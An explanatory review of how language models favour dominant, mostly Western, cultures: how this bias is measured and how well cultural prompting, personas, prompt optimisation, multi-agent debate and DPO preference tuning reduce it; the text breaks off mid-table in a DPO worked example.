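# Reducing language models' preference for dominant cultures: debiasing methods and how well they generalise

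## How models favour dominant cultures and how this is measured

Dominant-culture preference is a language model's tendency to choose or produce content from heavily documented cultures more often than the question warrants. People in most parts of the world now ask language models what to cook, what to name a child or how to behave at a wedding, and the answers favour a few cultures. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, for example, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) gave models Arabic sentences to complete and found that the models suggested alcoholic drinks even when the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer.

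Researchers have proposed many remedies, from adding a line to the user's question to changing the text models learn from. Whether a remedy works depends on how researchers define and measure the bias, and existing measures do not all capture the same thing.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model predicts text using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The user supplies a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or an unfinished sentence. The model divides the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

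Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts tokens across a large collection of text, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the real text slightly more probable. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) puts the size of this collection at trillions of words. Post-training is everything that follows. It usually starts with examples of good answers for the model to imitate, followed by rounds in which people judge which of several answers is better. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of material. Most post-training is a form of fine-tuning, and outsiders can also fine-tune a model if its developer has released the weights.

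Both the training text and human feedback can bias a model toward dominant cultures. A model sees far more text about a dish that appears on a million English web pages than about one that appears on a few hundred Amharic pages, and the people who judge its answers bring their own idea of a normal breakfast. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) found a Western bias in five OpenAI models and suggested three possible causes: the English wording of the questions, the skew of the training text, and the values of an American development team. The cause remained uncertain because OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained the later models.

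The probability of a given word is usually tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-probability. A word that is certain to appear has a log-probability of 0, and less likely words have negative values; a word at −5 is about 2.7 times as probable as a word at −6. The log-probability of a name that spans several tokens is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A researcher can put *sikhye*, a sweet Korean rice drink, and *espresso* into the same sentence and compare their log-probabilities, even if the model would have written neither. In this literature, a model "prefers" an item when the item has the higher log-probability or when the model picks it more often.

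### What counts as the bias

A model's default is the answer it gives when the prompt doesn't hint at a culture. A cultural cue is anything that hints at one, such as a country name, a language or a tradition. Prompts with an explicit cue are grounded contexts, and prompts without one are neutral contexts. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two Korean sentences, each with a blank to fill. In the grounded sentence, the writer says they must try a certain drink when they go to Korea, so only a Korean drink fits. In the neutral sentence, the writer says they are eating something today, so food from anywhere fits.

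A Western item is a mistake in the grounded sentence but a good answer in the neutral one, where bias can show only as a tendency towards Western items across many answers. Even then, the right default is debatable. Naous and colleagues point out that an Arabic speaker who lives outside the Arab world may want answers that fit where they live.

Preferring dominant cultures is different from lacking knowledge of other cultures. A model may correctly describe sikhye when asked, yet never suggest it to someone who wants a Korean drink. Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) explicitly make this distinction in *DiSCo*, and they also distinguish preference from values. A model's answers about religion or abortion may be closer to a Swede's than a Jordanian's even when its dinner suggestions for Amman are entirely appropriate.

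Stereotyping is a separate problem, because a model can stereotype a group while producing plenty of local content about it. Naous and colleagues asked several models, in Arabic, for stories about characters with Arab and with Western names, and compared the adjectives. Across models, the stories often described the Arab characters as "poor" and opened with their birth into a poor and modest family. Among male characters, the stories described those with Western names as "wealthy" more often. Every name, dish and street in such a story could be authentically Arab, so a remedy that only raised the share of local content would not remove the stereotype and might well make it appear more often.

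The favoured culture can also be non-Western. In some tests, models lean towards Japan, another well-documented country. They can also favour one region within a country, as when they treat one region's customs as those of all India. Most benchmarks compare local content with Western content, so most of the evidence concerns that comparison.

### An early count in eleven languages

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) made one of the first broad measurements in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*. They asked OpenAI's models, in English and ten other languages, to list ten items in each of eight categories: public holidays, songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, pieces of history and mountains. The In-Culture Score is the number of items out of ten that belong to the culture of the language used in the question, based on Wikipedia. For example, New Year's Day counts in every language,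 but Thanksgiving counts in English and not in Chinese.

ChatGPT averaged 7.3 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. GPT-4 averaged 7.5 and 1.2, and the older text-davinci-003 averaged 8.8 and 3.1. For songs, ChatGPT scored 10 in English and 0 in each of nine other languages. When asked in Chinese to list public holidays, it gave St Patrick's Day, Thanksgiving and Halloween, and placed the Lunar New Year ninth.

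The test was crude, although its flaws cannot explain a gap this large. The questions named no country, so a list of holidays from around the world was a reasonable answer, and ChatGPT's English list also included Diwali and Bastille Day. Language is also an imperfect proxy for culture, since, as Wang and colleagues themselves note, English is used in India and Australia as well as in the United States. They concluded that the problem had grown with each newer model, but that trend depends heavily on text-davinci-003's unusually high scores in Chinese (7.0) and Korean (5.9), and all three models are now several generations old.

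### Ranking local items against Western ones

A more controlled method fixes the sentence and varies only the item. Naous and colleagues built CAMeL, an Arabic benchmark, for this purpose. It holds 20,368 items in eight categories: personal names, food, drinks, clothing, cities, authors, places of worship and sports clubs. The team collected the items from Wikidata and web text, and native speakers sorted those without a country label into Arab and Western. The sentences, 250 grounded and 378 neutral, come from Twitter posts, with the original item replaced by a blank.

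The Cultural Bias Score (CBS) compares the probabilities a model gives to local and Western items of the same kind in a sentence. It pairs each of N local items with each of M Western items, and the sentence's score is the percentage of these N × M pairs in which the Western item has the higher probability. The model's score is the average over many sentences.

Suppose the sentence is "A representative Korean dessert drink is ___", and the candidates for the blank are two Korean drinks and three Western ones. The log-probabilities below are invented for illustration.

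| Drink | Group | In the sentence | Without any context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sikhye | Korean | −6.0 | −12.0 | +6.0 |
| sujeonggwa | Korean | −9.0 | −14.0 | +5.0 |
| espresso | Western | −5.0 | −7.0 | +2.0 |
| lemonade | Western | −7.5 | −9.0 | +1.5 |
| root beer | Western | −8.0 | −10.0 | +2.0 |

Comparing each of the two Korean drinks with each of the three Western ones gives six comparisons. Only espresso beats sikhye, but all three Western drinks beat sujeonggwa, a cinnamon punch. The Western drinks win four of the six comparisons, so the CBS is 67%. The ideal score here is 0% because the sentence asks for a Korean drink. For a neutral sentence, the usual target is 50%, the score of a model with no systematic preference for either culture.

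On CAMeL's grounded sentences, the average scores of the 16 models mostly fell between 40 and 60. A score near 50 is roughly what a model would get by ignoring the cue, so it does not show a strong preference for Western items. Comparison with the neutral sentences suggests that most of these models came close to ignoring the cue. GPT-3.5 scored 62 on grounded sentences and 61 on neutral ones, and the Arabic-English model JAIS scored 51 and 52. Some categories were much worse than the average. The larger version of the multilingual model XLM-R ranked Western places of worship above Arab ones in 84% of comparisons, on sentences about topics such as prayers during Ramadan.

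Models trained only on Arabic text did little better, with averages from about 46 to 57. Naous and colleagues suspect that much Arabic text is about Western subjects. To check, they fitted simple word-counting models to six Arabic text collections and computed the CBS of each. Arabic Wikipedia scored as the most Western, ahead of international news and general web pages, while local newspapers and Twitter posts scored lowest.

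Camellia extends the design to nine Asian languages (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati) and six cultures, with 19,530 items and 2,173 contexts. Naous and colleagues tested four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters: Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Aya Expanse and Gemma 3. They expected a sound model to score between 0 and 5 on grounded sentences, but most scores were between 30 and 40. Scores on neutral sentences were only slightly higher. Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so a model's origin seems to matter.

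Although the models favoured Western items in some other tasks, they were often more accurate with Asian items when the task was to find a named item in a paragraph. The exceptions were Llama and Qwen, which were more accurate with Western items in Vietnamese and Urdu.

Several features of the CBS affect how reliable it is. Camellia's broad "Western" label covers Europe and North America, including Mexico, but not Australia, so lasagne and a Norwegian first name both count as Western. The neutral sentences are neutral only in content, because the use of Korean, for example, already suggests a Korean context. The two benchmarks also score long names differently. CAMeL averages over a name's tokens, while Camellia multiplies their probabilities, which penalises names that break into many tokens, so scores from the two are not strictly comparable.

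Word frequency is a deeper problem, because a word that is common everywhere, like espresso, starts with an advantage that has nothing to do with the sentence. *CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the log-probability that the item has with no context. In the last column of the table, which shows the result, both Korean drinks gain more from the sentence than any Western drink does, so the corrected CBS is 0, compared with a raw CBS of 67. Both scores are valid, but the raw score is closer to what a user would see, while the corrected score isolates whether the model responds to the cue.

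Corrected scores also vary widely by language, which a single average for "Asian languages" would hide. Before any cultural training, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 47 on grounded Korean sentences and 13 on Vietnamese ones. On neutral Vietnamese sentences it scored 20, meaning local items outranked Western ones four times out of five.

The CBS also gives an obscure dish the same weight as a famous one. A model that ranks one well-known local dish first and forty-nine rarer ones below pizza will score badly, but it may still answer the user's question well. Finally, the method needs log-probabilities for words the researcher chooses. OpenAI did not provide these for GPT-4, so Naous and colleagues could not score it.

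### Choosing among equally valid answers

Forced choice also works with closed models, because it needs only the model's answer. Arora and colleagues published the DiSCo benchmark in September 2026. They started from BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries, and used a language model to remove the country from each question. DiSCo has 304 items on food, family and leisure, each with four options from different cultures. The options for "What do people usually have for breakfast?" are eggs (which the hidden key assigns to the United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (the United Kingdom). No option is wrong, so the test measures how a model's choices are spread across twelve cultures rather than its accuracy. The benchmark presents each item with its options in four different orders, so that a tendency to pick option A is not mistaken for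 a cultural preference.

Each culture appears among the options between 65 and 136 times, so raw counts would favour those that appear more often. The exposure-adjusted selection rate removes this advantage by dividing the number of times the model chose a culture by the number of times that culture was offered, then dividing the result by the sum of these rates over all twelve cultures. For example, if Spain is offered 120 times and chosen 30 times, while Greece is offered 70 times and chosen 21 times, Spain is chosen more often but has the lower rate, 0.25 against 0.30. If the twelve rates add up to 3, Spain's share is 0.083 and Greece's is 0.100. An even spread would give every culture 1/12, or 0.083.

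The six models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, Google's Gemma 3n E4B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek's V3.2. With no cultural cue in the prompt, their average shares were as follows.

| Culture | Share of choices | Multiple of an even share |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.182 | 2.2 |
| United States | 0.170 | 2.0 |
| China | 0.098 | 1.2 |
| South Korea | 0.097 | 1.2 |
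| Spain | 0.091 | 1.1 |
| Indonesia | 0.074 | 0.9 |
| Greece | 0.071 | 0.9 |
| West Java | 0.056 | 0.7 |
| Algeria | 0.055 | 0.7 |
| Assam | 0.047 | 0.6 |
| Ethiopia | 0.030 | 0.4 |
| Northern Nigeria | 0.030 | 0.4 |

About 35% of the models' choices were British or American options, and the British option was six times as likely to be chosen as the Ethiopian one. All six models showed this preference, DeepSeek most strongly and Gemma least. The cultures chosen least often were also the hardest to steer the models towards by naming a location in the prompt.

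Arora and colleagues attribute the pattern shared by the models to imbalance in the training data. That is plausible, but the study's design allows another explanation. People eat eggs for breakfast in dozens of countries, yet a model that picks eggs for that reason is counted as favouring the United States. Porridge is counted as West Javanese, although Scots eat it too. If the British and American options tend to be more widespread, every model would favour them, and agreement among the models would be weak evidence about their training data. The questions are also all in English, which is itself a cue towards the two countries that came first. The even share used as a baseline is a convention, under which Assam should receive as many answers as the whole of China. These objections cast more doubt on the exact size of the lead at the top of the table than on the results at the bottom, where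 two populous places receive little more than a third of an even share.

### Distance from national surveys

A third method compares a model's answers with those of real populations. The population data come mainly from the World Values Survey, which asks national samples the same questions about religion, politics and social norms. Its latest wave covered 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

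Tao and colleagues used ten questions from which social scientists draw a "cultural map" of the world, on subjects such as trust, national pride, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. One axis of the map runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Each country is a point on the map, and the researchers placed each model there by having it answer the same questions in the role of "an average human being". They measured a model's bias towards or away from a country as the straight-line distance between their two points.

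On a map of cultural values, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and its average distance from 107 countries and territories was 2.42. The four older OpenAI models were also close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Wang and colleagues had found a similar pattern using a differently scaled map and questions in the local language. ChatGPT's answers in Chinese, Arabic, Russian, Indonesian and Hindi were on average 0.39 from those of the populations who speak these languages, but only 0.10 from those of English speakers.

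The later paper *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B on a broader set of 101 survey questions. It compares the whole distribution of answers with that of each of 13 countries, because averages alone can hide sharp disagreement within a population.

Survey distance measures values, so it is at best indirect evidence about food, names or customs. Even for values, Tao and colleagues warn that although people's survey answers correlate with what they do, we can't assume the same of a model. Its answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it helps someone write a letter.

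The readings are also unstable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two could not be placed on the map because they refused too many questions. Llama 3.1, for example, refused those on homosexuality and abortion. The other ten, including the Chinese models, all fell in the self-expression half. But changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units, which is about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the earlier study.

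Nguyen and Ahmad then computed a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question. They added the variation in a model's answers across repeated runs to the variation across 30 wordings of the instructions, and divided the sum by the variation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), and in those cases one round of questions cannot reliably distinguish a model from the group average. A single survey run is therefore weak evidence that one model is a little closer to Japan or Jordan than another. The ratio concerns only differences between models, so it does not cast doubt on the lean they share.

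## The case for prompting a model with the relevant culture

The easiest response to a model's preference for dominant cultures is cultural prompting, which means telling the model in the prompt which country or culture it should answer for or as. The argument for it is that the trillions of words in the training text include Jordanian news, Korean recipes and Kenyan forum posts, and a model that predicts all of it well must have learned different patterns for each. On this view, the default is only one of many cultures the model has learned, and a sentence in the prompt can select another.

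Selecting a culture this way is almost free because it requires no training. It also works on models whose weights are secret, and the user can change or delete the sentence at any time. The alternatives that Tao and colleagues consider are less convenient. Few organisations can afford to fine-tune a model for their own country. Writing in the local language does not distinguish between the many countries that share Arabic or Spanish, and it does not help people who have to work in English but would rather not convey American values. App developers can also add the sentence for all their users. Luther and Brown (2025) do this in *The American Ghost in the Machine* by putting the country in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, and they recommend the approach because it scales easily.

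GPT-4o's result for Jordan is the clearest sign that a model already contains the relevant cultural information. When Tao and colleagues told the model to answer as a Jordanian, its distance from Jordan on the map of cultural values fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The weights were the same both times, so the model must already have learned a good deal about how Jordanians answer the questions used for the map.

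### Naming a country

The prompt in that experiment told the model that it was an average person born and living in Jordan, and that it was answering the survey question that followed. Tao and colleagues repeated it for 107 countries and territories with five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They averaged the results over ten wordings, with terms such as "typical person" and "individual", to reduce the influence of any one phrase. They tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI withdrew it before they could test the others.

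The human answers came from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, in waves from 2005 to 2022. Besides subjects such as trust and abortion, the ten questions behind the map cover happiness, respect for authority, signing petitions, homosexuality, post-materialism (putting self-expression above economic security) and personal autonomy, according to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026). A standard statistical technique combines the ten answers into the map's two coordinates, x and y, and the distance between a model and a country is

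d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²).

For example, a model at (2, 1) and a country at (−1, −1) are √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.6 apart. The table shows the average distance over all countries and the share of countries that the model moved closer to when the prompt named them.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
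| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

For the three most recent models, naming the country in the prompt helped for 71–81% of countries and cut the average distance by more than a third. The share of countries that improved is a poor guide on its own, because it counts any improvement, however small. GPT-3, for example, improved for four countries in five, but its average distance fell by only 0.28.

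In the remaining 19–29% of countries, the prompt made no difference or made the match worse. With GPT-4o, the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, which is about the average distance for a country the prompt does not name. Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland followed the same pattern. GPT-4o's default already matched all four European countries closely, so there was little room to improve. Taiwan, by contrast, was already a poor match, and naming it in the prompt increased the distance from 2.40 to 3.94.

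Luther and Brown found a similar weakness in newer models with a different questionnaire. They used 24 questions on work and life from which the social psychologist Geert Hofstede derived six cultural dimensions, and they tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, on six countries. Prompting reduced the total distance from the six countries for seven of the eight models. The exception, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, moved away from five of the six countries. The prompt for France backfired. It raised the models' combined distance from France from 1,310 to 1,489 points, and every model ended up closer to the United States than to France.

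How the prompt mentions the country also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares three wordings: "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan", and a question about how someone from Jordan would answer. The table shows how much each wording reduced the gap between the model's answers and the country's, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the model's ordinary answers in English.

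| Model | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction about other people worked best for three of the four models. Stating where the user comes from had the weakest effect, though it is the most natural thing to write in a chat. The gains are modest next to starting gaps of 0.31 to 0.37, but even a perfect forecaster could not have fully closed those gaps, because each model gave one answer per question and a single answer cannot match a population that disagrees. Gemini's lead is less certain than it looks because the model gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the prediction questions.

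The improvement was largest on religion and smallest on trust in institutions and on democracy. By country, it was largest for places such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's predictions were worse than its default. Together with the results for Finland and France, this suggests that naming a country works well when its people differ from the default in large, well-known ways, and poorly when the difference is subtle. This gives the method some support, since the people the default serves worst have the most to gain. But that support is limited to values. On the everyday choices in the DiSCo benchmark, such as what to eat for breakfast, Arora and colleagues found that naming a location widened the gaps between cultures.

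Prompting a large general model also did better than switching to a small local one. On Arabic questions that asked for a prediction, the four large models moved between 0.036 and 0.121 closer to the target populations, while Jais-2, an Arabic-centred model with 8 billion parameters, moved 0.022 further away. The difference in size makes the comparison uneven, but many users face this choice.

### Describing a particular person

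A country's name does not show whether a person is a student in Cairo or a farmer near Aswan. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) therefore used prompts that described individual survey respondents by region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. One such description, called a persona, might be a married, working-class woman of 45 from Aswan with little formal education. The study created 303 Egyptian personas and 303 American ones with the same traits apart from region, and compared a model's answers to 30 questions with those of the real respondents.

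"Anthropological prompting" adds instructions modelled on fieldwork. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) reprints a version of the prompt. In paraphrase, it tells the model that insiders and outsiders see a question differently, that a person's answer depends on their home, language, family ties and experience, and that no culture ranks above another. The model must write a paragraph of reasoning from the persona's point of view before it picks an option.

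AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, in English, with the Egyptian personas. The share of answers identical to the respondent's rose from 24.4% with the plain persona to 28.4%. A softer score, which gives partial credit on ordered scales (0.75 for an answer one step away on a five-point scale), rose from 0.48 to 0.51. The gains were mainly for personas from underrepresented backgrounds, which narrowed the differences between social classes and levels of education.

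These improvements are small, and their cause is unclear. The plain persona prompt asked only for an answer, while the anthropological one also asked for reasoning, so the reasoning alone could account for the gain. Asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in Arabic with the plain persona had about the same effect, raising the share of identical answers from 23.4% to 28.6%. But Llama 2, which Meta trained mainly on English, matched the Egyptians less well in Arabic. None of these changes brought the Egyptian personas close to the American ones, which already scored 0.66 on the softer measure with the plain prompt in English.

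Personas work better when they describe what someone believes. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) drew respondents from a country's survey sample and turned their answers to the map questions into short descriptions of their values. A model then answered other survey questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged the results. Across ten countries and twelve models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemma 4, these personas usually predicted the country's average answers more accurately than prompts that gave its name or a list of demographic traits. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana. Adding a person's nationality made little difference once the prompt described their values.

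This result only partly supports the idea that a cue is all a model needs. Naming a country relies on what the model already knows, whereas a value persona adds information from the survey. Value personas therefore depend on someone having surveyed the population, and they suit researchers simulating opinion polls better than everyday users asking for, say, dinner ideas.

### Telling the model to remove its bias

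A debiasing prompt asks the model to avoid or remove bias, and it need not name a culture. In *Purdah and Patriarchy*, Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) compared a general version with a specific one in ten South Asian languages. They had mT0-xxl, an open multilingual model with 13 billion weights, write stories, to-do lists and descriptions of hobbies for people of different religion, sex, marital status and number of children. Then they gave the text back with a debiasing prompt. The general version asked the model to rewrite the text without bias if it was biased, and otherwise to leave it alone. The specific version named the kinds of bias to look for, such as assumptions about religion or marriage.

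To score the results, the researchers translated the texts into English and measured how prominent 923 stigmatising or stereotyped terms were. The specific instruction slightly reduced bias in the Dravidian languages, such as Tamil and Telugu. Neither version of the instruction notably reduced bias in the Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, where the original texts were more biased.

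The experiment is only indirect evidence about dominant-culture preference because it tested one older model and measured stigma, such as linking single Muslim mothers with isolation. Its weak result is still unsurprising, because a model told to "remove the bias" has to infer what an unbiased answer would be with the same weights that produced the biased one, whereas "Answer as a Jordanian" specifies a target. Instructions to remove bias can also make a model somewhat less accurate on questions about particular cultures.

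### Searching for a better prompt

Since small changes of wording matter, a computer can look for good wordings systematically. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, did this with DSPy, a software framework that treats the text of a prompt as something to optimise. Their hand-written starting point was "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name. A candidate replacement might read: consider how religion, family and economic security shape opinion in this country, then give the answer a typical citizen would choose. (This example is invented.)

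The search needs a score, and Eren and colleagues used the distance on Tao's map. If θ is the wording of the instruction and C is the set of countries used in the search, the program looks for the θ that minimises

(1/|C|) Σ d(model with θ, country c), summed over every country c in C.

A separate language model writes candidate instructions, and the program tries each one on the model being improved and computes the average distance. Eren and colleagues compared two search methods. COPRO starts from an existing instruction and repeatedly rewrites it, keeping the best version each time. MIPROv2 starts with a more varied set, can add worked examples, and uses the scores so far to predict which combination to try next. To check whether a prompt worked beyond the countries used to find it, they searched on 80% of the countries and tested on the other 20%, rotating until every country had been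 in the test group.

The table gives average distances for five open models. Both automatic searches in it used a large proposer, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion weights.

| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | COPRO | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.37 |
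| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.36 |

Naming the country in the prompt helped all five models, which extends Tao's result beyond OpenAI's closed models. MIPROv2, an automatic prompt optimiser, improved on the hand-written prompt for four of them, and for Llama 4 it cut the remaining distance by more than half. For Llama 3.3, no automatic prompt beat the hand-written one.

The gains depended heavily on the proposer. Eren and colleagues repeated both searches with a proposer of only 1 billion weights, giving 20 combinations of model, search method and proposer. The automatic prompt beat the hand-written one in 8 of the 20, and in one of those by less than 0.01. A search like this needs a capable proposer, and the simple sentence is worth keeping as a fallback.

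The test held back countries but not questions, so the search could find wordings that suit these ten survey items in particular.

### Letting cultural personas debate

All the methods that name a country require someone to know which culture the answer should fit. When a prompt has no cultural cue, an alternative is to draw on several cultures at once. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes MACD, in which five copies of a model each play a different character: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a computer science student from Guangzhou, a public health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai.

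The debate has two rounds. In the first, the prompt tells each of the five characters to answer the question directly according to their own culture. In the second, each character sees the other four answers and revises their own, looking for common ground while keeping what is distinctive. A final call to the model merges the five revised answers into one, so each question takes eleven calls instead of the usual one. In one example about food, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on their own suggested dishes such as roast chicken and hotpot, while the answer after a debate also included mansaf, a Jordanian lamb dish, and ugali, an East African maize porridge.

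Tan and colleagues tested the method on 100 everyday questions in English and 100 in Chinese, about food, festivals, etiquette, daily habits and traditions. Other language models labelled each answer as Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern, biased towards some other culture, or free of cultural bias. An answer counts as unbiased if it leans towards no culture, either because it is general or because it covers several. The labels do not measure whether an answer is accurate or useful.

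The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's English answers that each judge called unbiased.

| Judge | Direct answer | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 94 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51 | 77 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 11 |
| GLM-4 9B | 99 | 99 |
| Mistral Large | 17 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 21 |
| Average of the eight | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Vote of judges with cultural personas | 69.0 | 86.0 |

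The average rose by ten points, but the judges disagreed so much that it means little by itself. After the debate, one judge rated 11% of the answers unbiased and another rated 99% unbiased. Under four of the eight judges, the share declined or stayed practically the same. For a steadier verdict, Tan and colleagues gave several judges different cultural personas and took a majority vote, which produced the rise from 69.0% to 86.0%. A tie between "no bias" and any other label counted as no bias. All the voters were GPT-4o, which had also written the answers and had shown the largest gain of any single judge. A panel of people from the cultures concerned would be more convincing.

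The cultural personas seem to matter. When GPT-4o debated without them, the average fell to 39.5% and the vote to 59.0%, both below the scores for a direct answer. In a separate test with Qwen3 32B as the judge, the unbiased share rose from 53% after one round of debate to 80% after two, then fell to 64% after three. Tan and colleagues suggest that a third round removes useful detail. They ran each test only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

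When GPT-4o judged its own direct answers, it labelled 40% of those to English questions Western. For Chinese questions, it labelled only 8% Western but 38% East Asian. Tan and colleagues conclude that changing the language merely moves the bias. A supporter of cultural prompting could read the same figures as a success, because the model adapted its answers to the language of the question. Debate suits questions meant for everyone, but naming a culture is better when the question comes from a particular place. Someone who asks in Chinese what to cook for the family may well want a Chinese dish, and a debate that steers the answer towards common ground would serve them worse.

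### Limits set by developers

A user's prompt can only change what the developer allows it to change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Guidelines, the lowest rank, are defaults that a model may drop because of context alone, including a user's history or other background knowledge. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localisation must never override anything ranked above a guideline, except to comply with the law. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the same rule but does not require them to.

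OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says the company wants its systems to reflect local norms and values, and that it is piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that draws on the national curriculum. Under its policy, localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must include a notice to the user of what kind of information is missing and why.

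This policy allows cultural prompting about food, names or manners, where many answers are equally valid, but it is harder to apply to values. It allows a model to predict how most Jordanians would answer a question about abortion, because the model is reporting a fact about Jordan. But if the model gave Jordanian and Swedish users different accounts of the arguments about abortion because of where they live, it would be changing the balance of what it presents.

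## The case for tuning models on local people's preferences

A cultural prompt affects only the conversations that include it. Preference tuning changes the model's default answers by training it further on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. After pretraining, a model can give many different answers to a question about breakfast or mourning, and post-training teaches it which ones count as good. If most of the judges come from a few countries, the model learns what people in those countries consider a good answer. Judgments from people elsewhere should correct that default, and the correction should persist without a prompt because it is stored in the weights.

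In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human judgments, the annotators for general questions were mostly in the United States (57.3%) or Canada (10.8%). Only 2.8% were in India, and none were in Kenya or Nigeria. This imbalance is avoidable, since only 5.6% of the annotators for the same project's multilingual section were in the United States, and 12.9% were in China.

The results also depend on the instructions judges receive and the answers they compare. Many projects give annotators a rubric, so a person in Delhi may apply rules that someone in California wrote. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India instead ranked answers only by their own opinion, with instructions to ignore what the company might value. Even then, judges can choose only among the answers they are shown, so if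 both answers suggest pancakes, a judge in Addis Ababa can't express a preference for an Ethiopian breakfast.

### How DPO works

Most research in this area uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Older methods first train a separate reward model to score answers, then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

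Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w (w for "winner") and a rejected answer y_l (l for "loser").

1. The developer makes two copies of the model. One, the reference model, stays frozen, and the training program adjusts the other.
2. Both copies compute the log-probability of each answer.
3. For each answer, the program subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the trained copy's. The result, called a log-ratio, shows how much more likely training has made that answer.
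4. The program subtracts the rejected answer's log-ratio from the preferred answer's to get the margin, m.
5. A formula turns the margin into a penalty, the loss, and the program changes the weights slightly to reduce it.

In symbols,

m = [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − [log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

loss = −log σ(βm)

π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the trained copy, with weights θ, gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the frozen copy's probability for the same answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The program averages the loss over many pairs.

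Suppose a Korean judge prefers an answer that recommends sikhye to one that recommends espresso. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Log-probability, frozen copy | Log-probability, trained copy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sikhye (preferred) | −42 | −39 | +3 |
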